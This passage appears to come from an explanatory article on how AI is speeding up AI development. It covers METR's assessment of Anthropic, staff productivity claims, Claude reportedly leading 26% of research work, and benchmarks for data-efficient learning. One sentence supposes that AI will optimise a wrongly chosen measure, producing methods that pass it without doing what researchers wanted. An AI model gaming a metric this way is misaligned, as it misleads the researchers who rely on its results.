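METR also saw no significant bottleneck in data, compute or algorithms over the next twelve months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't check the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had given METR figures on past improvements in data efficiency, which would help show whether AI is enabling models to learn from less data or just improving them in the usual ways.

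The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They may have overestimated, but 12-fold gains for some work are compatible with a doubling overall. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take half as long. Further speed-ups would then depend mostly on the other 45%, because making the first part infinitely fast would raise the overall gain only from 2 times to 2.2 times.

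The companies' own measures also show AI doing more of the work. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. He also notes that among the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most, usage rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, though this doesn't measure what they discovered. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research "intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

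All of this fits best with AI that is very good at carrying out research but less good at directing it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. According to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the headline estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR listed the index's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons it might be overstating the acceleration.

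Part of the data efficiency problem is well specified. Researchers can fix the training text at 200 million tokens, as Kim and colleagues did, and look for the model that best predicts unseen text. The measure is clear and the runs are small, so AI could try thousands of variations. It seems most likely to find large data savings here first.

A learner that could pick up a trade from a few months of ordinary work is harder to specify. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be useful tests, but like ARC-AGI-3 they leave out the slow feedback of real work. If researchers choose the wrong measure, AI will still optimise it, and someone has to notice that the winning method doesn't do what the researchers wanted.

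A laboratory could test each new learner by giving it a place on one of the laboratory's own research teams and checking after three months whether it had become a better researcher. The laboratory could test hundreds of learners at once, but each trial would still take three months.
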